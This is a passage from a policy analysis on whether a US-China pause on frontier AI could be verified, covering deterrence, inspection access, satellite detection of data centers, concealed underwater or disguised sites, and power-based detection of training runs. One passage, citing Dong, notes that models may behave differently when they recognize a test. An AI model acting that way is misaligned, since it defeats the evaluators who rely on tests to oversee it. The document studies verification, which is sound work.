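If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a decisive advance might come before spies could report it and leaders could agree on a response. China's companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, though they reveal more by publishing their models. An agent who can see how close a company is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the target may treat monitoring as theft.

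MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that represents its author's views and not the whole institute's, criticizes MAIM's "unclear and unmonitorable red lines." A government can't easily deter a rival from crossing a line if neither side knows where it is. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is definite, but checking it would require inspectors. The MIRI essay also mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That proposal also assumes that outsiders can recognize dangerous progress in time to stop it.

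Sabotage might also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that well-protected projects could become resistant to cyberattacks and covert interference. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A false alarm would also do more harm, because the mildest available response would be an act of war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresaw part of this problem. They want states to develop ways to distinguish threatening projects from data centers that only serve customers, and they hope AI will eventually help with verification if development becomes less centralized. AI Frontiers replies that those tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

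Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics by defending the prediction behind MAIM, which is that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that it would probably threaten to sabotage any project it saw as an imminent danger to its survival. This may well be right, but a government can act on a mistaken perception. If states are going to threaten each other's data centers anyway, poor visibility makes the threats more dangerous. That danger would also give Beijing a reason to show outsiders more, since Washington might otherwise attack a harmless data center that looked threatening.

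## The view that outsiders can raise alarms but not confirm compliance

Most researchers who study AI verification think that satellites, spies and trade records could expose a large violation of a pause, but that remote methods could not show that China was complying. A government that wanted that assurance would need some cooperation from Beijing, though possibly much less than a treaty with inspectors in every data center would require.

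Raising an alarm takes much less evidence than confirming compliance. One photograph of a large undeclared data center is enough to raise an alarm. To confirm compliance, analysts would have to rule out any such site in China, as well as forbidden work at every site they know about.

A search that finds nothing is still informative if it was likely to catch a cheater. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a probability *p* that China is cheating, and that surveillance would detect the cheating with probability *d*. If there are no false alarms, then after a search that finds nothing,

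chance that China is cheating = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If *p* is 20% and surveillance would catch 90% of cheaters, finding nothing lowers the analyst's suspicion to about 2%. If it would catch only 20% of them, suspicion falls only to about 17%. These numbers are illustrative, but the first case resembles a search for gigawatt sites and the second a search for clusters of a few hundred chips. For the largest sites, finding nothing therefore comes fairly close to confirming compliance. The case for needing China's consent is stronger for small clusters and for determining what known chips are doing.

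### What remote methods leave open

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think states can use remote methods to learn the "broad shape" of a rival's activities, such as its investments in computing and power. Intelligence agencies can also check a rival's declarations, which makes it riskier for the rival to leave a site undeclared. But one state can't reliably find out which computations another state's chips are performing. Hackers might learn a great deal about a particular data center, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could get dependable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers.

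The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. For outsiders to confirm compliance, China would therefore have to agree to some kind of measurement as well as to visits by inspectors.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, from the same month, covers rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It divides the problem into four questions. The last column of this table gives the mildest kind of access that seems likely to help with each one, chosen from the options in the two reports:

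| What a verifier wants to know | What it can learn remotely | Least intrusive access that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Are there hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips? | The location of many large sites; some chip purchases | Protection for whistleblowers, then interviews with staff |
| Does the declared work account for all the computing at known sites? | Rough estimates of capacity and power use | Power meters and similar sensors inside the site |
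| Did the developer produce its models in the way it claims? | Little, except through spies | Devices that record data passing between chips |
| Do the models, data and code follow the agreed rules? | Test results for released models | Confidential tests that reveal only the result |

Power meters would work as part of an audit. The operator declares what its chips did, and a small, secure cluster repeats parts of that work to check the declaration. Inspectors then compare the total declared computing with the total estimated from the meter readings. If the chips seem to have run at full load for 30 days, but the declared work would have taken only 20, the operator would have to account for the other 10 days. This comparison requires a good estimate of how efficiently the declared work should have run, a problem researchers have not yet solved.

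Checking a model against rules is harder because its developer will want to keep it secret. Harack and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic commitment, which is a short string that identifies data without revealing it. The developer's computers would produce these strings during training. Later, the developer would send the data to a neutral data center that both governments had helped to build and secure. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the strings and run the agreed tests. The other government would see only the results.

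In theory, this would protect the developer's secrets almost completely, but it would still require a lot of physical access. Both governments would have to inspect the hardware in all the relevant data centers and monitor it continuously, since the strings contain no information about chips left out of the system.

With several months of focused work, engineers might be able to build monitoring devices that sit outside the chips, according to Harack and colleagues. New functions inside the chips would take years to spread. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a state could probably get around either kind of device until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable if adopted at the time of writing, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. So even with China's consent, such an agreement would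 not have been verifiable immediately.

Their deliberately pessimistic assumptions are that developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, that the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly, and that the rules cover even secret military uses. A short pause that applied only to the largest clusters could be easier to check.

The two reports treat spying differently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts national intelligence as one of six layers of verification, and suggests that each layer could verify compliance on its own if states developed it fully. If so, outsiders could in principle confirm compliance without China's consent, since intelligence agencies need no permission. But the report also says that the effectiveness of intelligence is unclear and that third parties would have trouble checking the results. It treats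 satellite images as a less robust supplement to the six layers.

An agency with good sources in every leading Chinese laboratory might become quite confident that none of them was cheating, but it could not rule out a project its sources had never heard of. The same report describes whistleblower programs as relatively ready to use, but their value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A large civilian company probably has more potential informants than a small military project, which is also the kind satellites are most likely to miss.

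### Why access that reassures one side can endanger the other

Beijing might refuse access even if it intended to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare, according to an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but what it sees may reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, the two can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one.

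The trade-off is worst when remote monitoring isn't enough and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side, as they do in many AI data centers. To check whether a training run had stayed under a compute threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers could also reveal how quickly China can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

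Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish a weapon from civilian equipment and how closely the technology is integrated with civilian industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look like little else, so satellites can count them. A state can also show its silos to a rival without exposing the rest of its economy.

Biological weapons are at the other extreme. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may hold many trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent international verification system. Vaynman and Volpe's two properties help explain this, but countries also argued over commercial confidentiality, biodefense research and export controls.

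AI clusters fall between the silo and the fermenter. Like a silo, a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and network equipment, most of it from a short list of suppliers. But the same chips can serve customers, analyze intelligence or train a forbidden model, much as a fermenter can make different products.

The better comparison depends on what the agreement restricts. A limit on cluster size would be closer to counting silos, because the building itself could be the violation. A ban on certain kinds of training would be closer to the biological case, because inspectors would have to find out what permitted buildings were being used for. Governments could make inspections less threatening by keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. The United States and China could each start doing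 that without a treaty.

### Three warnings about verification

The War on the Rocks article applies these ideas to an agreement much weaker than a pause. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above a compute threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both could continue developing AI, but it would be harder for either to surprise the other. The agreement would appeal to both only if a small lead was unlikely to become a lasting monopoly, because a country that expected to win permanently would have little reason to warn its rival.

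The article gives three warnings about checking even this modest agreement:

- Access that provides assurance can expose secrets. Monitoring systems should therefore separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected country verify what they collected, kept and passed on. Whether this would work against a determined state is still a conjecture.
- Better AI makes monitoring more revealing. Analysts could use it to detect a forbidden run, but also to infer other things from harmless-looking reports. A series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. China would also have to consider what future systems could extract from data that the United States had stored.
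- Domestic opponents can exploit whatever doubt remains. Limits on access protect secrets but leave some uncertainty, which gives critics an argument for demanding more.

Addressing one warning can strengthen another. If engineers reduce what a monitoring device reveals, American critics may say that it no longer provides enough evidence. If negotiators then ask for more data, Chinese officials have more to fear from American analysts. Columnists such as Dossier's already call an agreement with China unverifiable, so partial readings from a Chinese data center would probably not satisfy them.

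AI could also make evasion easier. More efficient training methods, for instance, might let a developer build a dangerous model without exceeding the threshold. The inspectors' readings would still be accurate, but the agreement would no longer stop developers from building such models.

### Chinese views on inspection

It is uncertain whether China would ever consent to inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects China's civil nuclear sector under a treaty, working with two Chinese agencies, so Beijing does not object to foreign inspectors in all cases. But this precedent is limited, because China openly has nuclear weapons and the inspections concern civilian facilities, whereas a single AI data center might serve both civilian companies and the armed forces.

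Some Chinese experts argue publicly for verification. Dong Ting is a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) rejects the common advice that countries should rebuild trust before they cooperate. Dong writes that Cold War rivals used satellites, seismic monitoring and on-site inspections to check each other without waiting for trust.

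Dong wants third parties to test models for dangerous abilities before release, using repeatable methods. Computers would then keep tamper-evident records of which models ran and what they did, and cryptography would protect the models. Dong expects verification to have limits, partly because models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test. Verification would therefore have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

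This is quite close to what Harack and colleagues propose, but Dong is mainly concerned with the safety of models that companies intend to release, and a secret model would never reach the third-party testers. Dong also objects to an evaluation system built around American companies' closed models, which Beijing can't separate from those companies' interests. A Chinese official could accept every test Dong suggests and still refuse to let Americans search for hidden data centers.

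On November 24, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the United States and China could turn general safety goals into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could research verification in a way both would trust, since each might suspect a monitoring device that the other had designed. The paper is cautious about how soon any of this could happen, because some of the mechanisms are less mature than others and practical arrangements will need more testing and discussion with governments and companies.

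The joint paper and Dong's article show that Chinese scholars can publicly discuss outside checks on AI, but neither text commits the government to anything. Xi Jinping's statements have been much more general. At his November meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither goal necessarily involves inspectors.

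### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks have concentrated on warnings about accidents. The US and Chinese governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*). Trump and Xi made a new round of AI talks one of the main results of their Beijing summit in May 2026. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for serious AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

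Bessent said Washington wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world," according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the notification channel. It was still not working in mid-November, when VOA (2026) reported that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

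The channel could make false alarms less dangerous. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure by accident, their government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would give that assurance today. But a government that was secretly breaking a pause would be unlikely to use the channel to report itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies' own reports can't replace external oversight.

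The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 produced little that outsiders could check. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That promise is among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work, because armed forces keep such systems secret and move them around.

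Washington may be as reluctant as Beijing to accept foreign oversight. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," according to The Straits Times. The American proposals made public so far cover alerts and shared testing practices, so they would not require China to accept or reject inspectors.

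Even two willing governments would struggle to supply the necessary information. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

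China has stricter rules, including requirements for security tests and for tracing models, but several ministries and agencies share supervision and no single body specializes in AI safety. Zhao explained in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, that China's binding rules on generative AI apply only to companies that offer a service to the public. A model used only inside a company might fall outside them. Beijing might have to learn more about what its AI companies were doing before it could credibly vouch for them.

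## Whether data centers in China can be found from outside

Commercial satellites have photographed several large AI data centers in China, including Huawei's at Horinger, but nobody seems to have been trying to hide them. Monitoring a pause would be harder, because outsiders would need to find unannounced sites, and a developer might need only a small one.

### From a tip to an estimate

Epoch AI usually starts its search with a written source, such as a news story or a social media post, though it sometimes finds a new site while studying another nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that resembled a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

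Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide the analysts with free, frequent images that are coarse but good enough to show land clearing and new roofs. For more detail, the analysts buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. In these they look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation, because warehouses and factories rarely have all three.

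The cooling equipment also gives a rough idea of the site's size, because it has to remove about as much heat as the computers produce. Analysts count the units, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. From this, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

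Some estimates will be less accurate. The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double the estimate. Errors have been smaller in practice, and Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The true figure for Horinger, estimated at 170 MW, would then probably be between about 120 and 240 MW. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI's model once gave 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

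The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and network)

Analysts can't see the chips from above. Unless the owner has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from the chips the company is known to own, and assume that chips go into service about three months after their sale.

### Which steps fail in China

Tips about where to look are fairly easy to find in China, because cities advertise their data centers. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia that markets itself as "fertile land for tokens," the pieces of text that AI models process. The article gives the city's electricity prices and says that Alibaba's cloud company operates nearly half of its data centers. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, by sinocities, also started from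 public announcements.

Some of these tips are about data centers that have not been built. sinocities warns that developers had not yet broken ground on some of the announced projects, and Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a survey by a private intelligence firm and an American policy group, covers both completed sites and sites that had only been announced. Analysts need images to tell which sites exist. A more serious problem for verifying a pause is that a developer who was violating it would not advertise the project.

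Permits are the largest gap in the evidence on Chinese data centers. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the permit shows how many generators it has and how powerful they are. Applications sometimes include blueprints. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists regulatory filings among its evidence, but Epoch AI's estimates for three large Chinese sites do not. The three sites are Horinger, a campus in Ulanqab run by the data center company VNET (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*), and an Alibaba site near Zhangjiakou (*Alibaba Zhangbei*).

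| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chips assumed | A notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | How full the buildings are |
| VNET Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Who owns and uses the chips |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 | Nvidia H20 | The type of cooling |

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but the estimate for Horinger is two and a half times as high, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that the two sites contain different chips.

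At Horinger, the analysts used other evidence to make up for the lack of permits. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared its cooling estimate of 286 MW, which includes a building not yet in use, with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). To estimate the number of chips, Epoch AI had to assume that the racks were about 76% full, the reported rate for the surrounding district.

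Images can also show whether a building is running. Many satellite cameras record different colors a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes. Epoch AI saw these fringes above Horinger's first building in June 2025. It later saw water vapor over the cooling towers and cars parked outside another building. In September 2026 the local government announced that one more building had passed a step toward opening. The announcement contained some of the information that an American permit might have provided, and it helped Epoch AI estimate when the building would start operating.

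There is less evidence for the VNET campus. Epoch AI assumed that each building began operating three months after its structure was complete. It suspects that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, owns and uses the chips, but labels both guesses "speculative."

### How much of the world's computing Epoch AI has mapped

Coverage in Epoch AI's database has grown quickly. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI estimated that these held 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media. The share was 44% by September 2026, and the latest estimate, for December 3, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

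Globaia's *The Build-out*, which reuses Epoch AI's data, lists only three Chinese sites among the 86 covered in September. By late November, Epoch AI covered 99 sites. The Chinese total may have risen too, because Epoch AI has also estimated how long Huawei took to complete a building on its Wuhu campus.

Horinger, the VNET campus and Zhangbei together hold an estimated 236,000 H100-equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China has access to 4.6 million, about a million of them through cloud services abroad. If that is right, the three sites hold about 7% of the AI compute inside China. The share would be above 8% on ChinaTalk's lower estimate of 2.8 million, which includes chips abroad.

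None of these percentages is a detection rate. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. A site may be missing because nobody has had time to study it, and a government with more analysts and satellites could cover far more of China. But the 46% is weak evidence of how well anyone could find hidden sites, because Epoch AI relies heavily on news and announcements for its leads.

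### How small a site satellites can find

Recognizing a data center without a tip is a better test of what satellites could contribute to a pause. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer tested an image classifier that judges from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

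Those four were the only data centers below 10 MW in the sample. Clymer therefore had no examples between 3.2 and 10 MW, so his test can't show where in that range recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of large sites he tested nor his rate of false alarms. Both matter because a perfect score on a handful of sites would be weak evidence, and a program could also get a perfect score by flagging every large building.

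Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, combine this result with information about cooling equipment to estimate whether outsiders could find data centers of different sizes. They treat 10 MW as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it would be about 7,000 at the earlier estimate of 1,400 watts per chip.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling visible outside | If nobody is hiding the site | If a state is hiding it |
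|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but a search can't rule it out |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | A search can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning units | Not feasible from images | Not feasible from images |

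A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. It can fit into about 2,000 square meters but may need the kind of cooling towers usually found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

At 1,000 H100-equivalents, cooling equipment no longer distinguishes a data center from other buildings, because hotels, supermarkets and midsize offices use the same air-cooled chillers. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have air conditioning units similar to those it would need. Chinese buildings may differ, so a program trained on American images would need new tests before anyone relied on it in China.

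The 10 MW rule also has exceptions among data centers that nobody has tried to disguise. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, so a search based on cooling equipment could miss them, although Epoch AI says that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly and produce more heat in the same space.

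Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their limit of 10,000 rests on a single study by an outside researcher. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but smaller ones might also be found with more effort or with the better methods that intelligence agencies may have. Koopmanschap and Barten are even less sure about sites that a state deliberately hides, on which there has been little research.

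Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from an angle and in much finer detail, which would help with some of the smaller sites. But they can photograph only the exterior, and China can keep them out of its airspace.

### How quickly false alarms add up

Even an accurate program produces many false alarms when it searches a whole country for something rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that China had 20 hidden AI data centers among 50,000 buildings. The program recognizes 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings:

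hidden sites found = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms = 49,980 × 0.01 ≈ 500

Only about one in 27 of the flagged buildings would be a hidden data center.

Analysts would then look more closely at the 519 buildings on the list. If a separate check kept 90% of the real sites and removed 95% of the false alarms, about 17 real sites and 25 false ones would remain. An intelligence agency could investigate those 42 buildings one by one. But the search would have missed about three of the 20 hidden sites, and a developer might need only one site to cheat.

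The second check only helps this much if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If both depend on seeing cooling equipment from above, a building missed by the first would probably be missed by the second for the same reason, so purchase records or a witness would be more useful than another photograph.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year. At that rate, inspectors would need 26 years to visit all 519 buildings on the first list and about two years to visit those on the shorter list.

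The illustration leaves out ordinary data centers, which a program would correctly flag as data centers. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that China had 633 large and very large data centers in 2023. Many presumably had little to do with AI. If Beijing declared its AI sites under an agreement, analysts could cross those off, but they would still have to judge whether any of the others were used for AI. If an owner replaced the computers inside a known data center, the building might look exactly the same in a photograph.

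### Heat and electricity records

Thermal cameras measure the heat a building gives off, but those on most public satellites are too coarse to pick out a small data center. One thermal pixel from the American satellite Landsat 8 is 100 meters on a side, so it covers five times the footprint of a building with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The building's heat would blend with that of its surroundings.

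Newer commercial satellites have much sharper sensors. The British company SatVu's HotSat-2 has a resolution of 3.5 meters and works day and night, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). At that resolution, the same building would fill about 160 pixels. But factories can also be hot, so the camera would detect many buildings unrelated to AI.

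Thermal images are probably more useful for checking sites that analysts already know than for finding new ones. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal cameras on drones to tell when a data center has started operating. It can hardly do this in China, but a satellite might provide similar evidence for sites such as VNET's, whose opening dates are partly assumptions. Heat would show that the equipment was running, but not whether it was training a model.

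Electricity use can distinguish a data center from an office, because an office uses much less power at night while a data center's demand stays high around the clock. A utility could easily see a steady load of 10 MW in its records, but paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some using up to 500 MW.

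Smaller loads are harder to tell apart because there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which probably omitted many in China. For data centers above 0.1 MW (roughly 100 H100-equivalents), the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of American shops, cold stores and other businesses use comparable amounts of power.

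If a foreign government stole a Chinese utility's records, they still wouldn't show a site that generated its own electricity. But an on-site power plant takes up space and gives off heat, which could make the site easier to spot in images. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think power data would be most useful combined with images. Power data may show that an ordinary-looking building uses far too much electricity, and images may show suspicious equipment outside a building with normal utility bills.

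They are more doubtful that intercepted internet traffic would help. During training, most of the distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building, and the traffic in and out is modest and irregular. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so they could help confirm a suspected data center but would be of little use for searching a country the size of China.

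### Data centers under the sea

China already has underwater data centers, and their operator, Highlander, publicizes them. It put its first commercial module on the seabed off Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with about 400 servers, in 2025. A larger, partly submerged installation near Shanghai began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 MW. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. Such a run would need 150 to 200 MW.

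A rich and determined government could probably supply power to a data center on the seabed, and seawater would cool it. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one roughly every half hour. Many common faults require someone to clean a fiber cable or unplug and reconnect a component. On the seabed, the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits from ships.

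Outsiders would have trouble finding such a cluster once it was running. Ordinary cameras and radar can't detect equipment 30 meters down. Thermal satellites would have a realistic chance only over shallow or calm water, because in most coastal waters the sea would spread the heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than natural variation.

Sound would work slightly better. The transformers would produce a steady hum, but a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear it. China's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so the device would usually have to be inside it. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. A foreign navy might have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source, and the Chinese navy could detect the vehicle.

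The monitor's best opportunity is during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay cable, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot ships that stop broadcasting. Shipyards able to build submarines would probably make the sealed steel hulls, and analysts already watch those yards by satellite. China has such yards itself, so there might be no trace of the work in foreign suppliers' records, and the monitor would depend on images of the yards.

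Teague and colleagues expect repairs to provide more chances to detect the site, because ships would have to keep returning to the same place. The monitor could still miss a cable that the operator laid before an agreement took effect, or one that looked like part of a normal commercial project. Mass-producing the hulls could also spread the work across more shipyards and make it harder to track.

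### Underground sites and disguised buildings

The underwater study is reassuring, but hiding data centers underwater is an unlikely way to break a treaty. Teague and colleagues think underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be much easier to use. Technicians could reach the chips in either, and the construction would attract less attention than a fleet of cable ships.

An underground data center would still need electricity and a way to get rid of its heat, and building it would require excavation. Digging is visible from space, though it might look like mining. Vibration sensors could later detect equipment that cameras couldn't see, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the sensors have to be near the site and that damping could defeat them.

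Data centers disguised as industrial buildings may be the more serious problem for a monitor. Trucks can deliver the equipment along with other goods, and workers coming and going would look normal. Teague and colleagues think such a building might be easier to detect than an underwater site once it was operating, but this depends on its size. A factory hiding a 100 MW data center would need far more cooling than its official purpose explained, while one hiding a 1 MW data center might not.

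A new building gives analysts some warning. The first building at Horinger opened 20 months after land clearing began, and the first at the VNET campus opened after about 15 months. Converting an existing factory would give much less warning, because the land and roof would look the same as before.

### The comparison with China's missile silos

Commercial satellite images have exposed secret Chinese construction before. In the summer of 2021, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists soon reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, with room for about 110 more. Because Beijing had announced neither field, they are better evidence of what satellites can find than any data center that a Chinese city or company has advertised.

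The United States government seems to have known already. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said the public had found what the command had been saying all along. Intelligence agencies might likewise know of many more Chinese data centers than Epoch AI does, but outsiders cannot check.

China's builders covered the silo construction sites with large domes to hide the work from satellites. The domes concealed the details of each silo but helped reveal the field as a whole. The researchers recognized them from a missile training area elsewhere in China, and more than a hundred stood in a regular pattern across empty desert.

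Tunnels have worked better for concealment. China's missile forces have built thousands of kilometers of them, according to Chinese state media. In 2011 a team at Georgetown University suggested, partly because of the tunnels, that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads. Most specialists rejected the estimate, which was more than ten times their own. Analysts knew that the tunnels existed but could tell little from the entrances about what was inside. They would have the same difficulty with an underground data center, even if they saw it being dug.

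A data center is also harder to recognize than a silo, because it can stand in an industrial park among buildings of similar size and its design need not match any other. The silos were useful to China partly because there were so many of them, and one discovery led analysts to the rest. A developer breaking a pause might need only one building, so analysts would have no repeated pattern to search for.

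The silo researchers also didn't need to work quickly, since the fields took years to complete and a late count was still useful. Timing would matter more under a pause. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if governments tracked every new chip to a monitored site, a thorough search would be necessary only at the start of an agreement. In China, this tracking would require inspectors in the chip factories. If Beijing refused to admit them, new chips could go to places that analysts had already searched, and the search would have to continue throughout the pause.

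## Whether outsiders can tell that a training run is under way

Analysts who find a data center in China still have to work out whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The building, cooling equipment and chips can be the same in both cases. A pause would probably let companies keep serving customers with existing models, so a busy data center wouldn't be a violation in itself.

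Training differs from serving customers in how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results after each step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. All the chips therefore alternate between working hard and waiting in unison, about once a second. When chips serve customers, requests arrive irregularly, so the ups and downs in the chips' activity largely cancel out. An outsider who could observe this rhythm would have good evidence of a training run, but most ways of measuring it require a sensor on or near the site.

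### Total power and heat

Total electricity use is probably the easiest signal to obtain, for example from a utility's records, but it reveals little about the workload. A site that runs near full power for weeks may be training a model or just serving many customers.

Even the amount of computing is uncertain. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

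power = energy per calculation × calculations per second + overhead

A meter measures only the total energy used. The energy per calculation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading could therefore come from many calculations that each use little energy or from fewer that each use more.

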